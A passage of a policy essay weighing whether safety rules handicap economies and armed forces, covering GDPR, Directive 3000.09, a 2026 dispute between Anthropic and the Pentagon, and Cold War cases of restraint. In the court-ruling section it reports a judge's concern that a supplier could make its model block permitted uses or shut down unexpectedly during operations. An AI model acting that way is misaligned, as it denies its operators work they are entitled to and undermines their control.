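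Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that firms just under the 50-employee threshold were also less likely to innovate. To check whether the rules were responsible, they examined how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. Most firms innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

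Their estimate that the rules work like a 2.6 percent tax on profit helps explain why. A firm that earns one unit of profit per employee earns 49 units with 49 employees. If it hires a fiftieth, it earns 50 units but loses 1.3 to the rules, which leaves it with 48.7, less than it had before. A firm with 10,000 employees already bears the cost and keeps 97.4 percent of any profit it gains by growing.

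Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm that will cross the threshold anyway has reason to attempt an innovation big enough to make crossing worthwhile.

This study can't establish that regulation always leaves major advances unharmed. Labor rules make it more expensive to be a large firm, whatever the firm invents, but a safety rule for frontier AI applies to the new product, and a bigger advance may need more testing. Research on other labor laws also conflicts with the French result. Aghion and colleagues cite one study in which job protection reduced radical innovation but didn't affect incremental innovation, and others in which it increased innovation.

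### Europe's data law and the missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies may use personal data. It applies to companies anywhere that handle the data of people in the EU. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They report that the law drove out about a third of existing apps and that the number of new ones then fell by 47.2 percent.

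Developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed its cost, and the law raised costs while reducing advertising revenue. Because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, some of the apps they abandoned would have become hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32 percent.

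Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been removing many apps from its store at the same time. Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop, although the law covered its apps too. Google had also changed how it reviewed and ranked apps, which could explain part of the fall in new ones.

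These objections make the headline figures unreliable, but the law probably did some damage. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those answers don't depend on what Google was doing. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2024), a literature review, reports that studies of the law have largely, though not universally, found harm to firms, along with some improvements in privacy. It also warns that suitable comparison groups are hard to find.

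The law also seems to have affected AI research. *Redirecting AI* (VoxEU, 2025) describes a study of patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. Applicants with more exposure to European markets filed more patents for methods that need little data and fewer for methods that need a lot. Total AI patenting in the EU appears to have fallen, and established firms became more dominant. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) also examined the law's effect on AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, summarizes what appears to be this study in *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation* and reports a 10.8 percent fall in AI patents relative to countries outside the law.

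This is some of the most direct evidence for the handicap claim, since it concerns AI and a constraint that democracies adopted. But the GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many AI developers need, and applies to companies of every size, unlike a requirement that the largest developers test their finished models.

### When rules help

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can make firms more competitive, a claim economists call the Porter hypothesis. They reasoned that pollution is often wasted material, so a firm that has to reduce it may discover a cheaper way to work. They favored rules that set a goal and let firms choose how to reach it. One objection is that firms already have reason to look for savings, so a rule should help only if managers have been overlooking them.

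The evidence is better for the modest claim that rules redirect research than for the claim that they pay for themselves. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries facing higher environmental compliance costs later spent more on research, but did not clearly produce more patents. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) studied the EU's carbon market, which caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits. The market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10 percent without reducing their other patents. The shift toward AI methods that need less data is a similar change in the direction of research, except that total patenting seems to have fallen.

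Safety rules can also create demand by making buyers more confident. Suppose a safe medical AI system is worth $100 to a hospital and costs $80 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth $20 and costs $10. If half the systems on sale are unsafe and hospitals can't tell which, they will pay no more than $60, and the developers of safe systems will leave the market. A reliable test that adds $5 to the cost lets those developers sell at any price between $85 and $100. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars.

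Between 1879 and 1883, Italy, Germany, France and other European countries banned American pork, citing the risk of trichinosis, a parasitic disease. Congress introduced federal meat inspection in 1890 and 1891, and the main bans ended in 1891. American exporters regained customers abroad after their own government imposed inspection on them, though inspection wasn't the only reason. The United States also agreed to keep German sugar free of duty.

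But buyers, like the bondholders in Wellhausen's research, mostly reward protection that benefits them. A hospital has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make a biological weapon. Many frontier safety rules target harms of that kind, so customers probably won't cover their cost.

### Which rules would cost frontier developers most?

Much of the damage these studies find comes from costs that are the same for small and large firms. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up under the draft EU AI Act. That is 10 to 17 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns €2 million, and less than 0.02 percent for one that earns €2 billion.

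Frontier safety laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Alexander's estimate of $25 million for safety testing would be 5 percent of revenue for a company just over that threshold, which is a real burden, but it would be negligible for the leading companies. The French example suggests some firms might deliberately stay below the threshold, but an AI company whose revenue is doubling every year has little reason to, because it would lose far more in growth than it would save on compliance.

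Exemptions for small developers matter for competition with China because today's leaders were recently small. Anthropic, for instance, was founded in 2021. A costly rule for every developer might leave the current leaders unharmed but still weaken the country later by keeping out a company that would have overtaken them. The GDPR seems to have strengthened established firms, which suggests that AI rules could do the same.

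It may be a while before anyone has better figures than Alexander's. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and it covers too few companies for economists to study it the way Aghion and colleagues studied thousands of French firms. If one developer releases its next model late, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a safety test, a shortage of chips or a failed training run caused the delay.

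Requiring approval before release could hold back large companies much more than paperwork does. Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after a 1962 law required drug companies to prove that new drugs worked. The law was probably not the only cause, since drug innovation also declined in Britain, though by less. Drug companies could make up for some of the lost time because a patent protects a successful drug for years, but AI models become outdated much faster. If a model stays competitive for a year, a three-month wait would use up a quarter of its useful life, unless the developer could run the tests while finishing the model.

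## What legal limits cost armed forces, from past wars to military AI

An army that holds its fire may lose soldiers, not just sales, as a drug company does when it waits for approval. Studies of whether democracies are more likely to win wars can't measure that loss, because their data leave out the rules each army followed. Other researchers have compared places within single wars where an army killed, bombed or shelled civilians with similar places where it didn't. If restraint is a handicap, insurgents should have grown weaker where armies showed less of it.

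### Civilian deaths and later attacks

Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, studied Iraq from 2004 through 2009, using records of the place and date of each act of violence. Insurgent attacks in an area rose after Coalition forces killed civilians there. Attacks fell after insurgents killed civilians, except in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. In a 2010 draft, Condra and Shapiro report that the effect lasted less than four weeks.

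One explanation is that angry civilians stop telling soldiers where the insurgents are. Shaver and Shapiro tested this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2016), using declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. Tips fell after those forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents did so.

Worsening fighting could also produce the pattern, since it would increase both civilian deaths and attacks. The *Online Supporting Evidence for “Who Takes the Blame”* reports that the pattern holds after controlling for earlier trends and after excluding Baghdad. These checks make that explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because the deaths weren't randomly assigned.

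People in Afghanistan reacted more slowly. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found that civilian deaths in Afghanistan had no short-run effect on violence but raised it over a longer period, and only in the area where people had died. It found no similar reaction in Iraq. The two Iraqi results are compatible if people there reacted quickly and briefly, but that would mean the mechanism differed between the wars, and a third war might follow neither pattern.

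Shapiro quantified the Afghan result in a talk that RFE/RL reported. Avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians meant one fewer attack in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. In Helmand Province, avoiding ten such incidents meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

A rule can also cause more casualties among an army's own troops than it prevents. By those figures, this would happen if a rule prevented ten incidents in Helmand but denied air support to troops under fire, and two more of them became casualties. Some soldiers made this complaint after General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on Afghan homes in 2009. None of these studies measures the casualties that restraint causes, so they show that restraint has a military benefit but not that the benefit outweighs those casualties.

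In Vietnam, the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of the South. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) found in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* that bombing shifted control of hamlets toward the Viet Cong. They used the US military's own five-point ratings of control for hamlets that American aircraft bombed in September 1969, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2011).

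Pilots tend to bomb places where the enemy is already gaining, which could create the same result. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, avoided this problem by comparing hamlets that had almost identical security scores but could get different amounts of bombing. A computer calculated each score from information about the hamlet and rounded it to a whole grade, which planners used in choosing targets. Rounding made the differences in bombing between these hamlets close to random, so this is the most convincing study of the group. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Dell and Querubin also compared neighboring military regions and found that a strategy of overwhelming firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks.

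Evidence from Chechnya, however, suggests that indiscriminate shelling can reduce insurgent attacks. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) matched villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. He treats much of the shelling as nearly random because it followed no military plan. Good Authority reports that he attributes 29 percent of the shelling at Russia's main base, Khankala, to intoxicated soldiers.

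Counting attacks near a village for a limited time can miss revenge that comes later or farther away. Lyall's finding is still good evidence that brutality doesn't always backfire. Chechen insurgents may have been too weak to protect villagers, giving villagers reason to keep the insurgents away, while the Viet Cong could govern the hamlets they took. If so, restraint hurts an army more when its enemy is weak.

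### Limits that armies keep while they are cheap

Armies don't always obey the laws of war, which makes it harder to estimate how much obeying them handicaps an army. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow compared how well states followed rules on matters such as prisoners, poison gas and bombing in twentieth-century wars between states. Each side's behavior tended to follow the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies obeyed a treaty better if they had ratified it, while ratification made little difference to how autocracies behaved.

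Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco reached a bleaker conclusion in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), which covers wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions, including democracies, killed no fewer civilians on purpose than states that hadn't. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition and wars against guerrillas. This study looked at the killing of civilians, while Morrow's covered many rules, some of which, such as those on poison gas, are easier to monitor and to enforce by retaliation than the protection of civilians.

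Together they suggest that the evidence on restraint has a selection effect. If governments drop a limit when a war becomes desperate, researchers mostly observe limits when they hinder armed forces little. The modest disadvantage seen in past wars would then be a poor guide to how much a limit would hinder a country that had to keep it while losing. Morrow's result also gives some support to the handicap claim, since an army has less reason to keep a rule that its enemy ignores.

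Humane treatment of prisoners is a partial exception, because it can help an army even when the other side is cruel. Reiter and Stam argue in *Democracies at War* that soldiers surrender more readily to an army they expect to treat them well. Each surrender removes an enemy soldier without a fight. Suppose a soldier thinks he has a 20 percent chance of dying if he fights on. Surrendering improves his chance of survival if captivity carries a 5 percent risk of death, but not if it carries a 50 percent risk.

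World War II is the best-known example. The historian Christian Streit estimated that about 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured died in captivity. Those deaths gave soldiers still fighting a strong reason not to surrender. In 1945 many German soldiers fled west to surrender to the Americans or the British rather than to the Soviet army. However, the two fronts also differed in ideology, the scale of the fighting and what Germans had done there. Soldiers also surrender simply because they are losing, as tens of thousands of Iraqis did in 1991 after weeks of bombing.

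This benefit could disappear if machines made the decisions. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones, whose human pilots saw their gestures and guided them into captivity. An autonomous weapon that couldn't recognize a surrender would give the enemy a reason to keep fighting. But a humane rule changes the enemy's behavior only if the enemy knows about it and believes it will be followed, so a software test that nobody outside the army can see would not persuade anyone to surrender.

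### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

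Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The weapons must go through rigorous hardware and software checks. They must also be shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions, according to a summary by the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding.

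The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop," meaning a person who approves each attack, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this before the 2023 revision. The revised Department of Defense text also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed systems. Operator-supervised weapons can skip the senior review if they defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attack, the situation in which waiting for a person would be most dangerous.

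Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that the directive doesn't define an "appropriate" level of judgment and that high-level officials can waive the review for "urgent military need." Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people can't even agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and that the definitions need an update.

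The directive therefore delays the armed forces and makes them spend money on testing, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon. Outsiders can't estimate the delay well, because the department reveals little about its reviews and waivers.

### What the 2026 strategy changed

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 doesn't mention Directive 3000.09. But the directive is department policy, not statute, so the new board that can waive non-statutory requirements might be able to waive parts of it. The Department of War memo also requires the chief AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy.

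The memo changes incentives as well as rules. Seven "pace-setting projects" must each show results to users within six months. One looks for ways to fight with and against AI-enabled systems, and another develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. The chief AI office must measure how fast each project deploys its systems and report to the deputy secretary every month. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The memo sets no comparable measure for accidents or errors, so managers have more reason to shorten testing than to find faults.

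Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) sums up the press's interpretation of the strategy memo in its headline. The memo still has a section on "Responsible AI", but it concerns ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on lawful use. However, the laws of war and other statutes still apply, and the memo doesn't order anyone to build a fully autonomous weapon.

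### Chinese and Russian rules

It is hard to tell whether these American limits are one-sided. Neither China nor Russia has published a review procedure as detailed as Directive 3000.09. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that one would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to request a report on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favor, Russia voted against and China abstained.

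Published rules are only a rough guide to what an army does. A ruling party that worries about its own officers' loyalty may not want machines making decisions it can't supervise. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles and found Chinese defense experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and AI systems that commanders couldn't trust. So even if China has fewer legal limits on military AI than the United States, it may not be able to field it faster.

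### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon disputed limits that a supplier, Anthropic, had set on the use of its AI. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks, and the company's contracts barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei accept an "all lawful uses" term by February 27, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion.

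Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he writes that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models aren't reliable enough to control them. The department had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability. He also argues that surveillance law is out of date, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He adds that, to the company's knowledge, neither limit had slowed the armed forces' use of Claude.

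Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called "all lawful purposes" a "simple, commonsense request," Common Dreams reports. He said the company's terms could jeopardize military operations and that no company would dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions.

Parnell's argument about authority has some force, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions and says the department is free to choose another supplier. The two positions conflict only if the government may punish a supplier for declining to sell on its terms, or if nobody else can supply what it needs.

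The government did more than end the contract. On February 27, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI at about the same time. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

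Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1.

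Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to block uses the department believed the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also cited the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Neither passage describes an operation that had failed because of Claude's limits.

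On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials, including national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request a week later. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports their argument that the security rationale was a pretext, because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before it had prepared a formal justification.

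The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

### What the dispute cost each side

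Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. Anthropic is suing, so it has reason to stress its losses. In March, when it had reason to reassure customers, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. Both statements could be true if a few large customers left or others hesitated to sign.

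Much of the company's loss, whatever the total, came from the government's reaction rather than from the limits themselves. Without that reaction, declining two uses would have lost the company the revenue from those uses, or at most its military contracts. A democratic government made a self-imposed constraint much more expensive, which gives other suppliers a reason not to adopt one.

The largest visible burden on the armed forces was replacing Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the change had "been great." He said users of Maven, a military data and targeting system, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT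 better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. The order's 180-day deadline had passed about a week before he spoke, so even by his account, removal took longer than the order allowed.

Michael was defending his department's decision, and no independent test has compared military work before and after the change. An anonymous official was less positive, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed missing features, saying that users could not build AI agents or connect the government tool to an email inbox. If that is typical, outdated software slows the department much more than the two restrictions on use did.

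Michael also concluded that depending on one model had been a mistake, whether or not there was a dispute. When suppliers compete, one company's limit hinders the army less but is also less effective, because the army can buy a similar model without the limit. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of an autonomous weapon, but the United States could still build one. A law that bound every supplier would have more effect on military conduct, but it would also handicap the armed forces more if the forbidden use turned out to be important.

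### Speed and trust on the battlefield

Hegseth has kept pushing for speed since the strategy. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Guidance that followed in the autumn aims to speed up approval of weapons that can shoot down drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command for autonomous warfare.

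The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence for moving quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent of the time six weeks later because of Russian jamming. The shell had passed years of American testing, but that did not keep it accurate once Russia adapted.

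Autonomy can help against jamming. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The figures are rough, but even half that gain would matter. But Directive 3000.09 would not have held up many of these drones for senior review, because a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone through the last stretch. Such weapons need testing but not senior review. The clearest battlefield gain from AI guidance so far is therefore weak evidence against the directive's strictest rule.

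The war in Ukraine also provides evidence for realistic testing. Heather Somerville and Brett Forrest reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that most small drones from American start-ups had performed poorly there. They were expensive and prone to faults, and jamming often defeated them, so Ukrainian units turned to cheaper Chinese products. Early availability was of little use once soldiers stopped trusting the American drones. Some of the companies blamed American restrictions on parts and testing, which had limited what they could build and how fast. A rule that prevents a company from testing against jamming delays the weapon and makes it worse, so critics of bureaucracy and advocates of testing should both want to repeal it.

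Soldiers can also trust a system too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries, which can identify and attack targets largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later recommended that operators be more involved and have more control. Testing helps an army use a weapon well only if the crew learns from it when the weapon is likely to be wrong.

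Whether a test is worth the wait depends partly on how long the weapon will stay useful. Suppose it works for L months before the enemy finds an answer, and a test takes t of those months but raises the number of targets it hits per month from p to q. Testing first yields more hits if

q(L − t) > pL.

If a weapon stays useful for 12 months, a three-month test must raise its hit rate by a third to make up for the delay. If it stays useful for four months, the test must quadruple the hit rate, and if the enemy adapts in six weeks, as with Excalibur, a three-month test is useless. These thresholds are based only on hits on the enemy. Tests also prevent accidents like those with the Patriot, and civilian deaths of the kind that led to more attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the true thresholds are lower.

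By this calculation, full testing is worth the time for an aircraft that will fly for thirty years, but software that must change every few weeks should get a much quicker check. Directive 3000.09 already allows for this to some extent. It requires developers who change a system's software to run regression tests, which check that the update hasn't broken safety features that used to work, and to automate those tests where they can. An automated test might take only hours, so even a weapon that stays useful for just six weeks would lose very little of that time.

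## Historical cases of one-sided restraint in dangerous technology

No army has yet fought a long war against an equal under rules like Directive 3000.09. But during the Cold War, which lasted more than forty years, the United States gave up one kind of weapon, paused its tests of another, and held submarines in the shipyard for safety work. These steps resemble the ban, moratorium and testing requirement that people propose for AI. Each raises the questions of whether the Soviet Union exploited American restraint, whether it gained an advantage it could use, whether the United States could see what the Soviets were doing, and whether the advantage could have decided the contest.

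### Biological weapons after 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program but continue research on defenses. His reasons were mostly military. Biological weapons are hard to control, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

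The United States destroyed its biological weapons stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Britain had proposed a treaty that banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a text without either provision and signed it as the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program. That program became by far the largest any nation has undertaken, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

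The Soviet Union therefore cheated on a huge scale, but it is less clear that it was exploiting American restraint. Its program dated from 1928, when no other country had one. Some Soviet officials may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent working for the United States kept passing false reports of a secret American program to the Soviets until Washington ended the operation in mid-1971. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas as writing that such stories may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax work.

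Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists had convinced him that the false reports did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true if the reports influenced the size of one project but not the decision itself. To the extent that Soviet officials believed the reports, the United States lost part of the benefit of giving up its weapons by hiding that it had done so.

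The Soviet Union gained factories that could begin mass-producing biological weapons within a year of an order. But its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were Europe, NATO's forces there and China, so American troops and allies faced a danger that their governments did not fully understand. An American stockpile of biological weapons would not have protected them, though medical defenses and protective equipment might have. The threat of nuclear retaliation applied with or without such a stockpile.

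The Soviet biological weapons program employed 65,000 people, according to a review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. According to its catalog entry, the book shows that the Soviet government spent billions of rubles on research that added nothing to the country's security. That judgment is easier to make because no war came. In a European war, NATO commanders might have had to fight in protective suits even if the Soviet army never used the weapons.

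The program also killed at least 66 Soviet citizens in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union in 1980 of breaking the treaty, but American scientists disagreed for years about whether the meat explanation was plausible.

Better evidence came in late 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Leitenberg reports that American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the program, and that Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program existed in 1992. Talks about access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of them were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

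In the seventeen years between the signing of the treaty and the defection, the Soviet Union gained a weapon that it never used and that could not have overcome the American nuclear arsenal. American security suffered little, though more because of nuclear deterrence than because of the treaty.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm about fallout grew, and in 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each said they would stop testing while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. They did so without signing an agreement or allowing inspections. Before stopping, the two superpowers hurried to finish their experiments. They carried out 111 tests in 1958, far more than in any earlier year, and 77 of them were American.

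The pause in nuclear testing began in November 1958. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States no longer considered itself bound by it, but the country still did not test. France, which had not promised to pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons.

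It is debatable whether the Soviet Union cheated when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Soviet leaders had promised not to test unless Western countries did, and they cited French tests as justification. But they had plainly prepared in secret while talks continued. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July of the decision to resume. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others.

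The United States had no comparable series of tests ready. It resumed underground testing within about two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. In a speech that March, President John F. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains in weaponry. He argued that waiting had hurt the United States because a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium."

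The pause also hindered some safety work. Engineers worried that the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile could explode in an accident, so they added a mechanical safety device, but they could not try it out in a nuclear test. Years later, inspectors found that the device could jam, which would have made many of the warheads duds. A moratorium on AI training could cause a similar problem if researchers need to train a new system to find out whether a safety method works on it.

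Of these three cases, Kennedy's complaint is the best historical support for the handicap claim, because the Soviet Union prepared in secret and gained from it. But it could not turn the gain into superiority. The United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads in 1961, and the Soviet Union had roughly 2,500. The 50-megaton bomb was too heavy for any Soviet missile of the time. In 1962 the United States conducted 96 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 79. Although the preparations had escaped notice, no one could hide a large atmospheric test, because American aircraft collected the debris and instruments around the world detected the shock.

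The episode affected the treaty that followed. The Geneva talks had given diplomats years to work out where they disagreed, mostly over how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept on its territory. Fallout from the new tests then increased pressure for a ban. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both leaders wanted an agreement, and they had less to lose from one because both countries had recently completed large series of tests.

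In June 1963, Kennedy tried one-sided restraint again by pledging that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere. The next month, negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal because the two sides never agreed on inspections. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race, and most American nuclear tests took place after it.

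### SUBSAFE and the Soviet submarine fleet

The USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of American attack submarines, sank during a deep dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators never established the exact cause. The Navy told Congress that a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). In this account, spray shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks.

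During the *Thresher*'s last stay in the shipyard, inspectors used ultrasound to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on the condition that the work not delay the ship. About 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard.

The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. The program covers only the parts that keep water out and help a flooded submarine reach the surface. It sets requirements for their design, materials, fabrication and testing. Workers must record and sign for each job, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Work without a record does not count, even if it was done well. Separate offices set the technical standards, manage cost and schedule, and carry out audits, so a manager with a deadline cannot waive a requirement alone.

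The Navy's SUBSAFE rules kept submarines from going to sea. In a 1998 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Mark Bradley reports that the Navy had spent more than $500 million on SUBSAFE by about 1968 and expected to need at least $200 million more. A standard overhaul at the time cost a little over $20 million, so the total would have paid for about 35 overhauls. The average submarine was spending around 40 percent of its time in overhaul, although some of that was for refueling and ordinary repairs.

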